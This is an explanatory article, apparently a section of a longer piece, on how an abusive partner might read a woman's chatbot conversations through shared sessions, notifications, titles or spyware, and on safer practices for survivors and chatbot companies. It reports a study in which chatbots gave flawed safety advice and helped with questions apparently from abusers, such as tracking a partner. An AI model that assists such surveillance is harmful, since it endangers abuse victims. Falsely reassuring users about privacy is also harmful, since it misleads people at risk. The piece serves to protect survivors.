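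Two reports from late 2026 are closer to the example of the woman and her husband. Lenta.ru's *Мужчина прочитал переписку жены с ChatGPT и узнал неприятную правду* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a Reddit post by a man who read his wife's conversation with ChatGPT. He says she had written that a lack of money was keeping her from divorcing him. The post is hard to verify, but a controlling husband who read the same sentence would learn that he could stop his wife from leaving by keeping her short of money.

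*아내가 AI와 대화한 목록 보고 충격...불륜 알았습니다* (김, 2026) reports a South Korean case from a radio programme on family law. A man married for 16 years found signs of an affair in his wife's chatbot records after she suddenly asked for a divorce. It also discusses whether such records could count as evidence.

By October 2026, enough people were reading their partners' chats that Haupt asked therapists how people should handle what they find (*The New Relationship Minefield*, 2026). But these are individual stories that journalists and readers found interesting, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

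### Monitoring software

Monitoring software records what someone does on a device and lets someone else see the record. One type, a keylogger, saves every key the person presses. According to *Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?*, other programs can collect passwords, read emails and messages, listen to calls, or use the camera and microphone.

A keylogger on the woman's laptop could record her questions to ChatGPT but not the replies, because she doesn't type those. Software that captures the screen could record both. Using a temporary chat or a private browser window doesn't prevent this, because the software records the words while they are on her screen. It could also capture a locked chat once she has opened it.

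Such software is more limited on phones. An iPhone app normally can't read what another app displays, so some monitoring services instead collect data from the owner's iCloud account, using her Apple sign-in details. On Android, someone usually has to install the app on the phone and give it broad permissions. In both cases, the abuser often uses a passcode or password that would also let him read the chats directly.

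*Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?* lists unfamiliar apps, odd permissions, fast battery drain and heavy data use as possible signs of monitoring software. All of these can have harmless causes. For example, an old phone often has a weak battery. A phone with none of these signs may still have monitoring software.

If a partner repeats something she told only the chatbot, that is much stronger evidence that he has seen the conversation, but it doesn't show how. He could have read it on a tablet still signed in to her account, or through spyware, which many people would suspect first.

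The same confusion arises with "cloned" phones. One of Bellini's participants claimed that his former partner received all his texts because she had cloned his phone. Bellini couldn't check this, but a second device on the same Apple account can also receive someone's messages, without special software.

Even professionals find the subject difficult. A programme worker told Bellini about an abuser who boasted of putting spyware on his former partner's devices. The worker searched online to find out whether he could have done this without physical access to the devices, but found mostly adverts for spyware and anti-spyware tools.

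### What her husband sees

Suppose the woman has a free ChatGPT account and uses the app on an iPhone with Face ID. Last winter she also signed in on the shared tablet to help one of the children with homework, and she has forgotten about it. At 11.40 on Tuesday night, she asks ChatGPT whether it is normal that her husband checks her messages. ChatGPT titles the conversation "Husband checking phone messages".

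He probably sees nothing on the lock screen, because she reads the reply in the app and no alert is needed. If she had put the phone down before the reply arrived, he might have seen a notification from ChatGPT, but its text would have stayed hidden until the phone recognised her face. On many Android phones, he could also have read the title or the start of the reply.

An abusive partner who is the family organiser learns very little from that role. He gets no receipt for a free account and no report on another adult's screen time. He may find ChatGPT in the list of apps the family has downloaded. If he also manages the router, he may see in its log that his partner's phone contacted chatgpt.com, but not what she asked.

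On Wednesday afternoon, their son asks for help with fractions, and her husband opens ChatGPT on the family tablet. He sees "Husband checking phone messages" near the top of the chat list, taps it, and reads her question and the whole reply. She gets no alert. If she checks her active sessions that evening, she will see only the tablet.

Even if she had signed out of the tablet, he could still have found the chat on her phone, because he knows the passcode and already goes through her messages. He could also have looked at her browser history and email, or searched ChatGPT for his own name.

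Even then, he can't see everything. If she had used a temporary chat and closed it, he wouldn't find the conversation in her account. If she had deleted an ordinary chat before he looked, he couldn't open OpenAI's remaining copy. He also has no ordinary way to read the app's private files on the phone. If she had asked the question on her sister's phone, in her sister's account, it wouldn't appear on the family tablet or her own phone.

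She can't predict whether he will confront her that evening or say nothing and keep reading. He might also break her phone, as some of Bellini's participants did to their partners' phones, and then she couldn't use it to call for help.

### If they have separated

Now suppose she has moved to her sister's flat and changed the passcode on her phone. Her husband has kept the tablet, which is still signed in to her ChatGPT account.

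He can no longer see her lock screen or pick up her phone, and her phone no longer uses his Wi-Fi. But every new conversation still appears on the tablet, with its title and full text. He might have read that she doubted him when they lived together, but now he could read which solicitor she has chosen, when she collects the children from school, and what she plans to ask for in court.

She is also less likely to find out. At home, she might have noticed him with the tablet or wondered why he was asking certain questions. From her sister's flat, she can see only an entry in the list of active sessions, and only if she thinks to check it.

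This kind of access is especially worrying after a separation. Bellini found that men often described sending threats at the end of a relationship or after the partner had moved out. In one of the seven studies, participants admitted to using technology then to prolong the abuse. If a man is looking for a partner who has left, one question she asked a chatbot about schools near her sister's street could be enough for him to find her.

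If the tablet had never been signed in to her account, he could see very little after the same separation. He might still see a receipt or a newly downloaded app through the family group, but he couldn't read her chats without finding a new way into her account.

### Do the other traces matter if he knows the passcode?

Someone could object that most of the table is irrelevant, because an abusive partner who can unlock the phone and open ChatGPT can read the conversation itself and doesn't need a router log or a title in the browser history.

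Hiding a receipt or renaming a chat does almost nothing for a woman whose husband knows the passcode and opens the chatbot every evening. The same applies if a partner has a tablet signed in to her account.

But a partner who can read a conversation may not think to. A husband who checks his wife's text messages for other men's names may never open ChatGPT, especially if he thinks she uses it for recipes. A notification at breakfast or a suggestion in the browser could give him a reason to look. Hall already had the laptop password, but the chats stayed private until she saw the title.

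Other partners don't know the passcode, but they can still read an alert on a phone lying on the kitchen table, get a calendar reminder about a solicitor, or hear a question she asks the smart speaker.

The other traces also matter after the chat is deleted. If the woman uses ChatGPT's website and deletes the conversation at midnight, her husband can unlock her phone the next morning and find nothing in the chatbot, but the browser history may still contain "Husband checking phone messages".

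## How can the traces be reduced without creating new danger?

On Thursday morning the woman discovers that the family tablet is still signed in to her ChatGPT account. She could sign it out in a minute, but her husband would then see the sign-in page and might guess that she had found out.

NNEDV's *Technology Safety Plan*, a guide for survivors and the people who support them, warns that some abusers become more controlling and dangerous when they feel they have lost access to the victim. An unexpected sign-in page, a changed password or a chat that disappears overnight could make an abuser feel this way.

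She could also lose evidence, because the tablet would disappear from ChatGPT's list of active sessions. *What can I do to protect my safety*, a page on the US legal information site WomensLaw, gives a similar warning about connected devices in general. The chats may also be evidence if she described incidents in them soon after they happened.

The quickest way to remove a trace isn't always the safest. *Protecting clients from technology-facilitated abuse* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tells frontline workers that some clients may be safest if they change nothing on their devices.

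### What specialist services advise

Most specialist services suggest leaving the monitored phone alone and asking sensitive questions on another device. eSafety describes a safe device as a new or borrowed one that the abuser has never accessed and that has no link to the victim's existing devices or accounts. NNEDV prefers the word "safer", because no device is perfectly secure. Its *Securing Devices & Accounts* lists options including a friend's device, a library computer, a phone from a domestic violence programme and a pay-as-you-go phone bought with cash.

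A new phone helps much less if she signs in to her old accounts on it, because a sign-in alert could reveal the phone to her husband. NNEDV also warns that restoring an old backup may bring spyware back. It is safer to start with a new email address and chatbot account, and to keep her old phone number and email address out of the recovery details.

eSafety recommends that she keep using her known phone for everyday things, so that the abuser doesn't notice a change. She might go on asking ChatGPT for recipes in the old account and take her questions about leaving to the new one.

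Her husband could still find a second phone, and she might struggle to explain it. If she has nowhere safe to keep one, borrowing her sister's phone during a visit may be better.

eSafety also suggests a factory reset of the current phone for people who can't get a safe device. That seems a poor choice for someone who lives with the abuser, because he may well ask why her apps and photos have gone, and the reset can erase evidence. Prakash and colleagues add that spyware can survive a reset if somebody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions.

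The services also advise planning any change with an advocate, a trained worker who helps survivors weigh their options. She can judge better than anyone how her husband might react to a sign-in page, and an advocate can help her prepare for his reaction. In the US, the National Domestic Violence Hotline (800-799-7233) can connect her with a local advocate. The call may appear in her phone's call list, so she may prefer to use another phone.

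Some of the published advice conflicts. The Hotline tells visitors to its website to clear their browser history regularly, but NNEDV's *Seeking Help* (2022) warns that deleting the entire history may look suspicious to someone who checks it. NNEDV's warning fits this woman's situation better.

Other advice is out of date. *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*, from the local US service Next Step, refers to current court orders requiring chatbot companies to keep deleted chats, but OpenAI's general duty to do so ended in September 2025.

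### Saving evidence before changing anything

If she decides to end the tablet's session, she can first photograph the session list with a device her husband doesn't use, to keep a record of the tablet and the date of the sign-in. A screenshot on her own phone would go into her photo library, where he might see it.

NNEDV suggests keeping a log of the date, time and place of each incident and the technology she suspects was involved. She should keep relevant emails in the inbox, because a forwarded copy loses technical details that a court may need. If her husband might delete them, she can print them or take screenshots that include those details.

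Keeping records is risky too. NNEDV warns that some abusers become more violent or controlling when they learn that the victim is documenting what they do. It advises her to record only what is relevant, since the abuser may see the record one day. eSafety suggests storing records on a USB stick at a trusted friend's home. She shouldn't plug the stick into any computer the abuser can use.

Her ordinary ChatGPT account is a bad place for such a log, because anyone using the tablet could read it or delete it.

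### Which measure helps against which kind of access?

| Access he has | What can help | What stays exposed | Could he notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | Hidden previews for the chatbot and for email | The app's name on an alert, and any chat open on the screen | Perhaps, if he is used to seeing previews |
| Device | Another device, or a temporary chat in a private window that she closes afterwards | Older chats, and perhaps a few words in the keyboard's suggestions | A new passcode is obvious, but use of a friend's phone isn't |
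| Account | A new chatbot account with a new email address, used on a device he can't open | Everything in the old account | Probably not, if the old account stays in normal use |
| Administrator | A free account on the chatbot's website, over mobile data | Calls and texts on a shared phone plan | Probably not, but leaving the plan is obvious |
| Technical | A device he has never been able to use | Everything she types or reads on the monitored device | Very probably, if she removes the software |

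Hiding previews is the easiest of these to set up. She can do it for ChatGPT alone, so her text messages look the same as before. But it makes no difference once her husband has unlocked the phone.

A separate account protects her only on a device he doesn't use. NNEDV points out that even a strong passphrase may not help if the abuser can open the account from her device or monitor what she does there.

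*Cover your tracks online*, by the UK charity Women's Aid, advises against safety planning on any computer where someone else may have the administrator account.

Leaving a family phone plan removes one source of information but is almost impossible to hide. US survivors can leave without a termination fee under the Safe Connections Act of 2022. But in a survey by Prakash and colleagues, one survivor whose spouse paid the bills feared that a separate plan "could lead to an argument as to WHY" she wanted it.

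If a device has monitoring software on it, no measure she takes on that device will work. Removing the software would end the monitoring, but the *Technology Safety Plan Tip Sheet*, a Canadian guide, advises thinking first about how her partner may respond.

If she has moved to her sister's flat and her husband has kept the tablet, she has a stronger reason to cut off his access. She could stop using the old account for sensitive questions right away and end the tablet's session later, once she has saved the evidence and talked to an advocate. NNEDV advises removing unwanted devices from an account and then changing the password, so that he can't sign in again. She should do this on a safer device, because monitoring software could record the new password.

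### How good is a chatbot's own safety advice?

She might ask ChatGPT how to do all this. Prakash and colleagues tested such advice with 193 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, chosen to cover many kinds of abuse. Of these, 139 came from or represented survivors, and the other 54 looked as if an abuser might have asked them.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts checked 268 answers to the survivors' questions against trusted sources and rated 86% as flawed in accuracy, completeness or safety. Safety problems affected 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's. The specialist chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

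| Problem in the answers | Times found |
|---|---|
| No warning to avoid tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence | 88 |
| No warning that changes could lead to escalation | 80 |
| No advice to keep the phone or account as evidence | 46 |
| A VPN suggested against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment | 21 |
| Securing the Wi-Fi suggested when the abuser lived in the home, or against spyware | 19 |
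| New passwords suggested for shared accounts | 11 |

GPT-4o and Claude had an advantage in this test that they wouldn't normally have, because the researchers told them that the user was a victim of partner abuse and that her safety came first. A woman who asks only how to sign out of a tablet tells the chatbot much less about her situation. On the other hand, the models are old by now, and the test allowed no follow-up questions.

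Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors to rate answers from the four chatbots. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice. Their ratings were no higher for answers the experts considered flawless, though there were only 22 such answers. Survivors can therefore feel confident about following an answer that leaves out the most important warning.

Participants raised the fear of escalation 72 times in their comments. Another 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, and 41 of those were about Ruth, which began every answer with a standard introduction. One of Ruth's replies was 692 words long.

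*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a later study, found that the chatbots it tested could still leave out the risk of escalation, the need to preserve evidence, and specialist help. The study drew 2,797 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking and compared support from Google Search, Reddit, three general language models and two chatbots for survivors. It recommends giving advice in stages and stating clearly what is uncertain.

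### What should a chatbot say about traces?

If she asks whether it is normal that her husband checks her messages, the question itself suggests that he might read the answer. A useful reply could mention this before asking for details:

> "If someone else can open this phone or account, they may be able to read this chat. You don't have to change anything right now. I can suggest other ways to get advice if that would help."

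This example is invented, but it follows NNEDV's (2019) advice to human advocates on online chats. If a survivor is worried about monitoring, the advocate suggests safer ways to talk but respects her decision if she still wants to chat.

The chatbot's wording also has to be safe if her husband reads it. "Delete this chat before he sees it" would show him that she is hiding something, and could lead her to destroy evidence. The chatbot can't be sure who is typing, since he may have picked up the tablet.

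A chatbot shouldn't promise that a conversation is private or that deleting it removes every trace, because it normally can't tell who else is signed in or what is on other devices. NNEDV's *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide for advocates, warns that false reassurance from a chatbot could delay a survivor in seeking help from people.

A paragraph about spyware could also needlessly frighten the many people who ask about an argument or a jealous partner but aren't in danger. If chatbots gave the warning in every conversation about a relationship, people would probably stop reading it. The warning makes more sense when someone mentions a partner who checks their phone, knows a password, controls an account or seems to know too much. The chatbot can explain more if they ask.

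*Securing Your Device*, a page from an NNEDV app, has a good example of a short warning. Just before its links, it tells readers that pages they open may appear in their browser history and suggests using a safer device if that worries them.

The part of the system that writes chat titles needs its own instructions, because even a careful reply can lead to a revealing title.

Researchers don't yet seem to test whether chatbots warn users that somebody else might read the conversation. In June 2026, *Same violence, different answer* (2026) collected 3,528 replies from seven chatbots to requests involving coercive control. It scored whether each reply named the control, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to privacy, but not whether the reply included this warning.

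Support workers have asked for similar warnings in their own tools. *Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues) describes Tech-Buddy, an AI assistant for technology advisers, lawyers and others who help survivors, not for direct use by survivors.

All nine interviewees said they would use AI in some way, but as an aid rather than a replacement. One wanted the tool to warn that a change "might alert the other person". Another complained that some recommendations didn't mention possible drawbacks. Interviewees also asked for a short overview with expandable details, sources they could check, and a running checklist for consultations.

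These findings are preliminary and come from a very small group. The researchers are still comparing Tech-Buddy with general chatbots, so they don't yet know whether its advice is better.

### What could the companies change?

A warning depends on the chatbot recognising the situation. Changes to the product would also protect people who never mention their partner.

| Change | What already exists | Cost for other users |
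|---|---|---|
| Neutral titles | Renaming by hand in most services, and a generic browser tab in Gemini | Old chats are harder to find |
| No chat text in notifications by default | Hidden text on locked iPhones with Face ID, but usually not on Android | People have to open the app to learn what an alert is about |
| A lock | ChatGPT's new locked chats, and a lock for single apps on recent iPhones | An extra step, and trouble for anyone who forgets a PIN |
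| Clear session lists | Lists for ChatGPT, Claude and Google accounts | More entries and alerts to check |

Neutral titles work only if they don't stand out. If a service gave them only to sensitive chats, a list might read "Banana bread", "Fractions homework" and "Private conversation", and an abusive partner would know which one to open. An ordinary but vague title such as "Family question" would be better. The service could also let people choose neutral titles for all their chats, so those who rely on descriptive titles could keep them.

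Notifications are easier to fix. A chatbot company could send "Your reply is ready" on every phone and leave out the conversation's title and the answer unless the user asks for them. Most people would need just one extra tap to read the answer.

A lock helps against someone who picks up the phone for a minute, but it may provoke a partner who expects to see everything. He can demand the PIN, and if the lock is new, he may ask why she needed it. The NNEDV app described in *Securing Your Device* requires a passcode from everyone, so the lock doesn't single anyone out. A general chatbot could hardly require one, because most people use it for everyday things like recipes.

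Better session lists would help her find the tablet. They could show when each device last opened a chat and keep ended sessions visible for a few weeks. But her husband could read the same list, so it shouldn't give precise locations. The device's name and the time would often be enough.

Companies could also make signing out less conspicuous. If every session expired after a month, a sign-in page on the tablet would be routine and wouldn't show that she had done anything. But other users would also have to sign in more often, including people who struggle to remember passwords.

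Visitors to the Hotline's website can leave it quickly by clicking an "X" or pressing Escape twice, a feature the big chatbots don't seem to offer. The quick exit helps when somebody walks into the room, but it doesn't remove the visit from the browser history.

### Would these features also help abusers?

A lock that hides a woman's chat about leaving her husband could also hide a chat in which he asks how to track her phone. All four chatbots that Prakash and colleagues tested could help abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers.

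A locked chat or a vague title could also hide a warning from the person in danger. If a woman happens to see on the family laptop that her husband has asked a chatbot how to follow her car, she learns something that might save her life.

Even so, a controlling husband probably gains less from these features than his wife does. He can put a passcode on his own phone and refuse to share it, but she may be forced to share hers. A locked chat also stays on the company's servers, where the police may still be able to get it with a warrant. Companies would do more good by having their chatbots refuse to help him track her than by making his chats easier for her to find.

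The objection is much stronger against features that hide who has used an account. If a company let people remove entries from the session list or switch off sign-in alerts, the husband could use her account without leaving a sign. People need ways to keep a conversation private, but the account's owner should always be able to see which devices have used the account.
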